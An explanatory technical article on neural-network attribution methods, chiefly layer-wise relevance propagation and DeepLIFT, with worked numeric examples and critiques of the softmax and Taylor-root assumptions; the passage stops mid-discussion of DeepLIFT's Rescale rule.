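# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT: How They Attribute a Network's Output, and What a Linear View Misses

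## Attribution, class scores and probabilities

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model on one input. For example, if the input is a photograph and the output is a score for the label "dog", an attribution method gives every pixel a number, its attribution, that represents how much the pixel contributed to the score. Developers use attributions to find out why a model went wrong, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, both about ten years old, are two widely used attribution methods for neural networks. Each starts from a score at the output and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share.

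A classification network first computes a raw score for each class, then converts the whole list of scores into probabilities. LRP and DeepLIFT usually explain a single raw score, but readers usually care about the probabilities.

### From input to probabilities

A feedforward neural network takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and transforms it in layers. Each unit, or neuron, forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the computation as a recursion that begins with g⁽⁰⁾(x) = x:

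f⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = W⁽ᵏ⁾ g⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(x) + b⁽ᵏ⁾,  g⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = ReLU(f⁽ᵏ⁾(x)).

Here W⁽ᵏ⁾ is the table of weights of layer k, and b⁽ᵏ⁾ is its list of biases. The last layer omits the ReLU. Its outputs are the logits z₁, …, z_C, one score for each of the C classes.

For any given input, each ReLU is either on, and multiplies the value it receives by 1, or off, and multiplies it by 0. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where V combines the products of the weights and a is the total contribution of the biases. Hein and colleagues call a set of inputs that share such a formula a linear region. Its boundaries are flat, and crossing one switches at least one unit, which may change V and a. Convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling preserve this structure.

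*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a minimal example with one input and one ReLU: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The ReLU is on when x is below 1, so f(x) = x, and off when x is above 1, so f(x) stays at 1.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)).

The resulting list p = (p₁, …, p_C) is the predictive distribution. Its entries are positive and add up to 1. The ratio of any two entries, p_j / p_k, equals exp(z_j − z_k), so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes no probability, a property called shift invariance. A class's logit alone does not determine its probability. In a three-class problem, for example, a logit of 3 gives a probability above 0.999 if the other two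 logits are −5, and exactly one third if they are also 3.

### Gradients and Taylor terms

The long-accepted way to attribute a linear model's prediction is to multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. The products add up to the prediction minus the intercept. The gradient offers a way to extend this method to networks. It is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which measures how fast the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In a linear model the gradient is the list of coefficients, which suggests using xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ as the attribution of feature i in general, a method called gradient × input.

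A Taylor expansion shows what the gradient leaves out. For a smooth function and a small change Δ of the input,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

The first-order term, ∇f(x)·Δ, is a sum with one entry per feature, so it is already an attribution. The second-order term uses the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. This term contains products such as ΔᵢΔⱼ, which belong to pairs of features. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that several existing methods keep only the first-order part, on the assumption that the function is almost linear near the input.

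A linear approximation can fail badly for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Both derivatives are zero at the origin, so a first-order expansion from there gives no change, and the second-order term supplies the entire output. At (1, 1) both derivatives are 1, so gradient × input assigns 1 to each feature, for a total of 2, twice the output.

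### Completeness and Integrated Gradients

Completeness rules out such totals by requiring the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in the output between a reference x′ and the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the reference, or baseline, by arguing that people blame something by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For an object-recognition network, they suggest a black image, on which the prediction should be close to neutral.

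Gradient × input can also fall short of the required total. In the one-ReLU network at x = 2 with reference 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. The same thing happens in a full-size network. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog by the developers of Integrated Gradients, describes a 22-layer image classifier that gave a photograph of a fireboat the correct label with probability 0.999961. Gradient × input, summed over the whole picture, came to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Dimming the picture step by step toward black hardly changed the probability until the brightness had fallen to about a fifth of the original.

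Part of that flatness comes from the softmax. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ here, so the gradient of p with respect to the pixels would be tiny even if the logit responded strongly to them. This is one practical reason to explain the logit instead.

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, f(x) = Vx + a. Gradient × input sums to Vx, so it misses exactly the constant a. In the one-ReLU network, this constant is the entire output beyond x = 1. A ReLU network without biases has a = 0 in every region, so its attributions sum to the output even when f is nonlinear. Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient × input satisfies completeness only when f is linear is therefore too strict.

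Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, restores completeness by averaging the gradient over the straight line from the reference to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

On the one-ReLU network, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance 2 gives an attribution of 1, which satisfies completeness. Completeness holds in general because, by the chain rule, the rate at which f changes along the path is the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which requires one gradient computation.

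Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but does little to determine how it is divided among the features. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with reference (0, 0) assigns ½ to each feature. With reference (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ changes along the path. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. Sarpong and Commey treat both as correct, but for different comparisons. This seems right, but it also means that a method can satisfy completeness and still divide the credit in a way that few users would expect.

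### The linear view

LRP and DeepLIFT, as ordinarily applied to classifiers, share a simplified view of the network, which we can call the linear view. It combines three simplifications, and a method can adopt one without the others.

**One additive number per feature.** Sarpong and Commey, following earlier work by Lundberg and Lee, express this as a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the network:

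g(m) = φ₀ + φ₁m₁ + … + φ_d m_d.

Each mᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if the reference value takes its place, φ₀ is the output at the reference, and φᵢ is the attribution. LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients fit this form but compute the φᵢ differently. g matches the network's output when every feature is present, but may not match it when some are absent. For x₁x₂ and reference (0, 0), the surrogate built from Integrated Gradients gives ½ when only x₁ is present, although the true output is 0. No two additive attributions can match the output for all four combinations of present and absent features, because the product is 0 unless both features are present.

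Ordinary backpropagation computes gradients by multiplying weights and derivatives along every path from the output back to the input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that one common variant each of LRP and DeepLIFT performs the same computation, but with a ratio replacing the derivative of each nonlinearity. In LRP the ratio is the unit's output divided by its input, and in DeepLIFT it is the change in output from the reference divided by the change in input. These ratios are fixed for a given input, so the network computes the score from the features using only multiplication and addition, and the score can be split into shares. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such ratios do not in general obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways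 can receive different attributions. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it uses only true gradients of the whole function.

Ancona and colleagues define attribution for a single target neuron. The backward pass starts with that neuron's score in LRP, or its change from the reference in DeepLIFT, and assigns zero to every other output. The other classes' logits therefore don't affect the attribution, even though the target class's probability depends on all of them. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, see a latent problem in this. Their experiments concern networks that predict directions and rotations, where an attribution can credit inputs that change only the length of an output vector, which does not affect the final prediction. A similar problem can arise in classification because class probabilities stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount.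 A feature that raises all logits equally gets credit for the target logit without changing any probability.

Feature contributions that add up in a logit no longer add up when the softmax converts the logit to a probability. Suppose there are two classes, one logit stays at 0, and two features each add 2 to the other logit. The probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with one feature and to 0.98 with both, so the same feature adds 0.38 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, raises this objection to additive methods that credit the parts of a language model with shares of a logit. *IG-Lens* instead integrates gradients through the softmax, so that the contributions of successive layers sum exactly to the change in one word's probability. This still explains only one class. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024)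 goes further by making each feature's contribution a list with an entry for every class. These contributions also add up, but under a special rule for adding such lists.

### Three meanings of curvature

Critics of the linear view often say that it misses curvature, a word that covers three separate things. The first is the curvature of the network's scores. In a ReLU network, the scores bend only at the kinks between linear regions, where the curvature diverges, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. The second is the curvature that the softmax adds, which remains even inside a single linear region. Singla and colleagues show that, inside such a region, the Hessian of the usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class, comes from the softmax alone. The third is the geometry of the set of predictive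 distributions. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) represent this set as part of a sphere by measuring distance with the Fisher–Rao metric, which reflects how easily one can tell two distributions apart.

These can occur separately. A model with exactly linear logits still has nonlinear probabilities. The spherical geometry defines which path from one prediction to another counts as straight, and it does not depend on the network.

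### A three-class example

A model with two features and three classes is enough to separate the softmax from everything else. Its logits are

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = 2x₁,  z₃ = 0.

The input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0).

| Class | Logit at (0, 0) | Probability at (0, 0) | Logit at (1, 1) | Probability at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.260 |
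| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.035 |

The probabilities at the input follow from exp(3) ≈ 20.09, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, each divided by their sum, 28.47.

The model's logits are deliberately linear, with no hidden units, kinks or biases, so the attribution of any single logit to a feature is beyond dispute. It is the feature's coefficient times its value, and gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both give this result. Any disagreement between an explanation of a logit and an explanation of the probabilities in this model must therefore come from the softmax.

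## Layer-wise relevance propagation

The attributions in the three-class example are indisputable only because its logits are linear. When hidden units come between the features and the score, each unit mixes several features, and there is no longer one agreed way to divide the score among the features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP divides the score one layer at a time, and they call each neuron's or pixel's share its relevance.

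Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a classifier f with one real-valued output, which is positive if an image contains a certain object and negative if it does not. It assigns each pixel d a relevance R_d. Positive relevance counts as evidence that the object is there, and negative relevance as evidence against it.

### Conservation and messages

The central requirement is conservation. The relevances in every layer must add up to the same total, the output score:

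f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (upper layer) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer below) = … = Σ_d R_d (pixels).

To achieve this, LRP sends messages along the connections, in the opposite direction to the network's ordinary computation. Let Mᵢⱼ be the message from neuron j to neuron i, one of its inputs in the layer below. The messages must satisfy two conditions:

Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ = Rⱼ,  Rᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

The left-hand condition means that the messages neuron j sends sum to its own relevance. The right-hand one defines the relevance of neuron i as the sum of the messages it receives. Two adjacent layers therefore have the same total relevance, which is the sum of all the messages between them.

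Like completeness, conservation fixes only the total. Bach and colleagues show this by dividing a linear classifier's score among its features in proportion to the absolute value of each feature's term. If the terms are 3 and −1, the score is 2, and the two features receive 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to the score, but the feature that lowered it appears as evidence for the object. They prefer to give each feature its own term, here 3 and −1, plus an equal share of any bias.

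"On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation" defines LRP as "a set of constraints that the solution should satisfy" rather than as an algorithm, so different algorithms can qualify and give different results. A pixel's LRP attribution therefore depends on the rule that computes the messages, so any report of it has to name that rule.

### The propagation rules

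Write aᵢ for the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ for the weight of its connection to neuron j. Neuron i then adds uᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum that neuron j computes, which is sⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias. The simplest rule divides relevance in proportion to these amounts:

Mᵢⱼ = (uᵢⱼ / sⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Later papers call this proportional rule LRP-0 or LRP-z. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the overall sum receives relevance of the opposite sign to Rⱼ. The rule does not use the derivative of the activation function. Once Rⱼ is known, the redistribution depends only on the inputs to neuron j, so the same formula works for ReLU, the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent and even functions with jumps.

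Biases break exact conservation because, under the proportional rule, the messages from neuron j add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/sⱼ) instead of Rⱼ. The bias absorbs some relevance if it has the same sign as the sum sⱼ and injects some if it has the opposite sign. To make the totals match, users can spread the difference over the inputs, but the network doesn't determine how to divide it.

The proportional rule also becomes unstable when large positive and negative inputs almost cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives 10 and −9.9 and has no bias. Its sum is 0.1, so it sends messages of 100 and −99. The ε rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

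Mᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ / (sⱼ + ε · sign(sⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

Adding the stabilizer ε multiplies every message from the proportional rule by |sⱼ| / (|sⱼ| + ε), and ε absorbs the rest of the relevance. With ε = 0.1, the neuron above sends 50 and −49.5 and loses half of its relevance. A neuron loses almost none of its relevance when |sⱼ| is much larger than ε, and nearly all of it when ε is much larger than |sⱼ|.

The αβ rule avoids the cancellation altogether by handling positive and negative inputs separately:

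Mᵢⱼ = (α · uᵢⱼ⁺ / sⱼ⁺ + β · uᵢⱼ⁻ / sⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ,  with α + β = 1.

Here uᵢⱼ⁺ and uᵢⱼ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of uᵢⱼ, and sⱼ⁺ and sⱼ⁻ are their totals, each including the bias if it has the matching sign. Biases can still absorb relevance, but there is no stabilizer to absorb more. Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1, which sends twice the neuron's relevance to its positive inputs and −1 times that relevance to its negative inputs (2 and −1 for the neuron in the example). With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive inputs receive relevance. Some papers, including the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), write β with the opposite sign, so that α = 2 goes with β = 1.

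When a neuron has no negative inputs, the β fraction in the formula is zero divided by zero. If a program drops that term, α = 2 doubles the neuron's relevance, so the software must handle this case separately to preserve conservation.

### Two rules, two signs

A network with two features and two hidden units is enough to see how much the rule matters:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  y = 2h₁ + h₂.

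The network has no biases. At x = (2, 1), h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, so y = 5. The hidden units h₁ and h₂ contribute 2 and 3 to this output, and these contributions are their relevances under both the proportional rule and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

The rules give different results one layer down. Under the proportional rule, h₁ has inputs 2 and −1 with sum 1, so it divides its relevance of 2 into 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The inputs to h₂ are 2 and 1 with sum 3, so it sends 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, and the attributions are (6, −1). If only positive inputs count, h₁ sends all its relevance of 2 to x₁, while h₂ still sends 2 and 1, so the attributions are (4, 1).

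Both pairs are arithmetically correct and sum to 5, but x₂ has a negative contribution in one and a positive contribution in the other. Starting from (0, 0), where y = 0, setting x₁ to 2 raises y to 6, and then setting x₂ to 1 lowers it to 5, so x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes −1. In the other order, x₂ raises y to 1 and x₁ then raises it to 5, so x₂ contributes 1 and x₁ contributes 4. Each pair matches one order of changing the inputs in this example, but this does not hold for every network.

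However, (4, 1) is misleading as a description of how x₂ affects this prediction. Near this input, the network computes y = 3x₁ − x₂, so a small increase in x₂ lowers the output, and removing x₂ raises it from 5 to 6. The scores don't show this because the positive-parts rule discards the connection through which x₂ lowers h₁.

The ε rule, applied to the hidden units with ε = 1, gives (3.5, −0.25), and the stabilizer absorbs the remaining 1.75. It absorbs half of the relevance of h₁, whose sum is small, but only a quarter of that of h₂, so the negative attribution shrinks proportionally much more than the positive one. By contrast, adding a bias so that h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) would raise the output to 6, but the proportional rule would still give the inputs (6, −1) and assign the remaining 1 to the bias.

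### Root points and deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rival method that does not work layer by layer. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion of the whole classifier around a root point x₀, an input at which the score is zero:

f(x) ≈ Σ_d ∂f/∂x_d(x₀) · (x_d − x₀_d),  with f(x₀) = 0.

The root point serves as the reference. Because a positive score means that the object is present and a negative score means that it is absent, they regard a score of zero as "the state of maximal uncertainty". The expansion explains how the input differs from that state. They argue that the gradient at the input itself does not explain this difference, since it may point toward a local peak of the score and away from the nearest decision boundary.

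The root should lie close to the input, because the neglected higher-order terms grow with distance. One way to find a root is to search along the line between the input and another image whose score has the opposite sign. But good roots are hard to find. A local search can end at an image that looks identical to the original, and the difference between them then explains nothing to a human. A straight line toward another photograph passes through blends of the two that resemble no natural image.

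Samek, Arras and colleagues add in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a ReLU network without biases has an easy solution. Dimming the image toward black keeps it in the same linear region, and in the limit the terms add up to the output. But a black image is usually so far from the original that the expansion produces spurious negative relevance.

LRP needs no root point, but in 2015 its inventors left open whether there was an analytical justification for making messages proportional to the weighted inputs. Later that year, Grégoire Montavon and several other LRP developers introduced deep Taylor decomposition to provide one. It replaces the single expansion of the network with a small expansion at every neuron, where roots are easy to find.

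Take one hidden neuron with weights w, bias b and output ReLU(w·x + b). Its output reaches zero on the flat surface w·x + b = 0. Starting from x and moving in some direction v, one meets that surface at the root point

x̃ = x − v · (w·x + b) / (w·v).

The first-order terms of the expansion around x̃ then give feature i the fraction wᵢvᵢ / (w·v) of the neuron's relevance. Each choice of v produces a rule. Without a bias, moving along x leads to the origin and gives the proportional rule. Moving only along the features with positive weights gives the z⁺ rule, which is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 when all inputs are positive. Moving along w leads to the nearest root and gives the w² rule, in which each feature's share depends on its squared weight and not on the inputs.

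In the two-hidden-unit network, these choices give the following results.

| Rule | Root for h₁ | Root for h₂ | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 6 | −1 |
| z⁺ (positive parts) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| w² | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

To extend the rules to deeper networks, Montavon and his co-workers assumed that each neuron's relevance equals its output times a positive constant. Every neuron then behaves like the single neuron above, and a program can apply the rules without computing any roots. They originally advised using the z⁺ rule for inputs that cannot be negative and the w² rule for inputs that can take either sign.

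### The objection of 2022

Many users treated this derivation as a reason to trust LRP. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) concluded that it does not support that trust, partly because the theory leaves the choice of roots open. The table gives a small example, in which three permitted choices divide the same output in three ways. Restricting roots to the range of the inputs does not determine which root to use, because many roots lie within any given range.

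The choice of roots leaves even more freedom in a deep network. Each step down the network differentiates the relevance produced by the step above. If the root in the step above depends on that layer's input, the root's derivative enters the formula. The theory does not constrain this derivative, so a suitable choice of roots can produce any attribution. If the roots are instead constant within each linear region, the recursion reduces to the gradient of the logit times the distance from the root, which is gradient × input when the root is zero. This is a problem for deep Taylor decomposition, which was designed to be more stable than the gradient.

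Sixt and Landgraf's other argument concerns where the roots lie. If the root and the input lie in different linear regions, the error of a first-order expansion has no bound. They proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root is valid, but the usual rules include no step to keep the root inside that region. The assumption that relevance equals output times a constant has the same weakness, because the constant can hold only within one region.

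They tested this with 1,000 random inputs on an untrained network with random weights and three layers of ten units each. For the γ rule, a later variant that gives positive weights extra emphasis, 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the proportion of roots in the input's region may be lower. In 13.85% of cases the root gave the same network output as the input, so it could not explain the output. None of the four rules they tested kept every root in the input's region.

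One untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, which was the aim, but it doesn't show how often roots fall outside the input's linear region in networks that people use. In the two-hidden-unit example, every root in the table lies on the edge of that region, the expansions are exact, and all three rows sum to 5, yet the attributions differ. The freedom to choose roots therefore seems the more serious objection, because it would remain even if every root were valid. The LRP rules are still usable as rules, but users cannot decide which one to believe by appealing to Taylor's theorem.

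### What the original experiments measured

Most of the evidence in the 2015 paper consists of heatmaps for the reader to judge. For the polygon experiment, Bach and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, rather than a neural network. It used counts of local image patterns to decide whether a tile of 102 × 102 pixels contained a polygon. The negative examples contained only circles or nothing. They attributed the classifier's output using a Taylor expansion for the top step and LRP for the steps below. Pixels near polygons came out positive, pixels near circles weakly negative and empty areas close to zero, although the training labels did not specify where the shapes were. This visual evidence is fairly persuasive because the correct answer is obvious.

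The heatmaps for photographs are harder to assess. With a similar classifier on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, blue sky received positive relevance for "airplane", and wood and plaster that resembled fur received it for "cat". For ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes in the version used here, the team used a ready-made network and showed heatmaps for a few pictures. The heatmaps highlighted a rooster's comb, but also the road under a tabby cat, which resembled the cat's fur in color and texture. The richly patterned wallpaper behind a table lamp received little relevance, which suggests that the method does more than trace edges. The paper also includes two failures, both pictures of toilet paper, for which the heatmaps were uninformative and the network's scores were low. All of these results were judged by eye, as was the comparison of rules. Setting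 ε to 0.01 gave the most detail and the most negative relevance, while ε = 100 gave smoother and more positive maps.

The experiments on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, come closer to a test. One network had two hidden layers of 400 units and classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly. The heatmaps explained its logits, before the softmax. When the digit was a 2 and the chosen class was "6", the heatmap marked the lower part of the digit as evidence for "6" and the upper arc as evidence against it, as a person might. The researchers also compared the heatmaps with a map of how often each pixel is dark in the chosen class relative to all classes. They show the agreement in pictures of individual digits and treat it as a sign that the attributions are plausible.

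The main measurement used a larger network with 99.2% accuracy, trained on shifted and noisy copies of the digits. The researchers sorted pixels by relevance, flipped them from black to white or the reverse, and recorded the prediction. On average over all ten digits, flipping the most relevant pixels first made the score of the true class fall quickly, until the network predicted another digit. The score fell much more slowly when they flipped pixels with relevance near zero. When they computed relevance for the class "8" on an image of a 3 and flipped the pixels with negative relevance, which counted against "8", the network eventually classified the image as an 8. The same procedure did not clearly turn a 4 into a 9.

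Bach and colleagues call this analysis "semi-quantitative" and concede that digits favor their method somewhat. The comparison with neutral and random pixels shows that the ranking contains information about the network. It does not show that LRP ranks pixels better than gradient × input or any other attribution method, because they did not flip pixels in the order given by another method. The comparison tests the order of the attributions and, to some extent, their sign, but not their size.

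The heatmaps were deliberately not scored by whether relevance falls on the object, because a blank area can also be evidence. For example, the open top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, and flipping highly relevant background pixels around a 3 turned it into an 8.

### Choosing rules layer by layer

Early applications used one rule throughout the network. This works for shallow networks, but in deep ones the proportional rule and the ε rule with a small ε produce maps that look like noise, much as gradient × input does. The αβ rule gives cleaner maps, which however hardly change when the user asks about another class. Practitioners gradually began to mix rules. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the usual combination for convolutional image classifiers:

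- In the fully connected layers near the output, use the proportional rule or the ε rule with a small ε. These layers combine evidence for and against each class, and the signs should survive.
- In the convolutional layers, use the αβ rule, usually with α = 1 or, in the sign convention used here, α = 2 and β = −1.
- At the input, use the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, or the zᴮ rule, a product of deep Taylor decomposition. Extending the flat rule to more of the lower layers makes the map coarser.

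Until then, the evidence for this recipe had come from people looking at heatmaps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. The combination of rules located objects better than a single rule did.

The 2015 paper warned against scores of this kind, since a network may correctly use evidence outside the bounding box. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tried to address this problem by covering either the object or the background with average colors. Covering the object lowered the logit of the correct class more, so the networks relied mainly on the object. That justifies the score on average, but it would still penalize an accurate heatmap for an image in which the network used the background.

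This combination of rules has since spread to other fields. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) used ε = 1 in the classification layer and α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers of networks that detect tumors in tissue images. They compared the heatmaps with thousands of cells that a pathologist had labeled, and the relevance scores identified cancer cells clearly better than chance. This tests the network and the rules together, so it doesn't show whether other rules would have worked as well. In earth science, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes the combination as the suggested best practice for deep convolutional networks.

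*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) mentions α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer as a simpler default for images, with nothing to tune. The two-hidden-unit example makes this a poor choice for anyone who cares about negative evidence. Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, instead recommend the more flexible approach of combining the proportional, ε and γ rules. They advise users to inspect the layers and ask what kind of explanation people find easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf quote this advice and take it as an admission that the choice lies with the user, which seems fair. Ease of understanding is a reasonable aim, but it is different from accuracy about the network. Most of this advice also concerns convolutional networks, and transformers need further rules for attention.

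A more recent approach uses an optimizer to make this choice. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) write in *EVO-LRP* that the usual reasons for assigning rules to layers still lack rigorous validation. They keep one rule for the whole network but tune the rule's parameters separately in each layer, using an evolutionary search that repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. The search used 64 ImageNet images and rewarded heatmaps for faithfulness to the network, for concentration on few pixels or for stability under small changes to the image. The resulting maps look sharper, but a search that rewards concentration will produce concentrated maps whether or not the network relies on few pixels. The faithfulness results are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but reports values above 1.

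## DeepLIFT

LRP's proportional rule sends no relevance through a ReLU that is off, because its zero output adds nothing to the layer above. But a ReLU being off can matter to the prediction if a different input would have switched it on. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues built DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) on this observation in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016).

In one example, a small network has two inputs and a hidden ReLU that outputs 2 when both inputs are 0. If both inputs fall to −1, the ReLU switches off and the network's output drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient at that point is zero, so gradient × input attributes nothing to either input. DeepLIFT splits the drop of 0.4 between them, assigning about −0.13 to one and −0.27 to the other.

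Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, revised the method and described two related failures of the gradient. One is saturation, already familiar from the one-ReLU network. A version with two inputs is

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂),  y = 1 − h.

The output stops rising once the inputs sum to 1, so the gradient at (1, 1) is zero. Removing one input at a time also shows no effect, because the output is still 1 when the other input remains. The second failure occurs at thresholds. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input assigns x a contribution of 0 at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01, it assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output has risen only to 0.01.

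### Differences and multipliers

DeepLIFT compares the network's state on two inputs instead of measuring its slope at one. The user chooses a reference input and runs the network on it, which gives every neuron t a reference activation t⁰. The difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. If x₁, …, x_n are neurons in an earlier layer that together determine t, their contributions C(xᵢ, t) must satisfy

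C(x₁, t) + … + C(x_n, t) = Δt.

Shrikumar and her co-workers call this property summation to delta. At the input, it is the same as completeness. In the intermediate layers, it corresponds to LRP's conservation, except that the contributions sum to a change in the output rather than the output itself.

To pass contributions backward, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference:

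m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx.

It resembles a partial derivative, but for a finite change. Multipliers also have a chain rule of their own. If the inputs xᵢ feed hidden neurons yⱼ, which feed an output z, then

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z).

Under this rule, the inputs' contributions sum to Δz, because multiplying m(xᵢ, yⱼ) by Δxᵢ and summing over i gives Δyⱼ, and multiplying m(yⱼ, z) by Δyⱼ and summing over j gives Δz. Once a program has a rule for each kind of unit, it needs only one backward pass, like the one that computes a gradient.

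### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a weighted sum s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, the Linear rule assigns wᵢΔxᵢ to input i, so the multiplier is the weight. The bias is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels out. DeepLIFT therefore needs no rule for the bias, which in LRP absorbs or injects relevance.

The Rescale rule applies to functions of a single input, such as a ReLU. If h = f(s), s is the only input, so it contributes all of Δh and its multiplier is Δh/Δs. When Δs is close to zero, the software uses the derivative instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

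In the saturated network with reference (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and h falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is ½. Each input therefore contributes ½ to the output's rise from 0 to 1. For the threshold unit with reference 0, DeepLIFT assigns x a contribution of 0.01 when x = 10.01, as it should.

The two-hidden-unit network from the discussion of LRP shows how the reference enters. Its formulas were

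h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  y = 2h₁ + h₂.

Let the input again be (2, 1) and the reference be (0, 1). At the reference, h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and y = 1. At the input, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and y = 5, so DeepLIFT attributes the change of 4 in y.

The sum inside h₁ rises from −1 to 1, but h₁ rises only from 0 to 1, so this ReLU's multiplier is ½. The sum inside h₂ rises from 1 to 3 and so does h₂, so its multiplier is 1. The chain rule gives x₁ a multiplier of 2 · ½ · 1 + 1 · 1 · 1 = 2. Since Δx₁ = 2, its contribution is 4. x₂ has the same value in both inputs, so it contributes 0.

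LRP's (6, −1) divides the whole score of 5 between the two features, while DeepLIFT's (4, 0) attributes the rise from 1 to 5 entirely to the first feature.

### Inputs that cancel

Rescale has a weakness of its own, which Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate with a network that computes the smaller of two positive numbers:

o = min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂).

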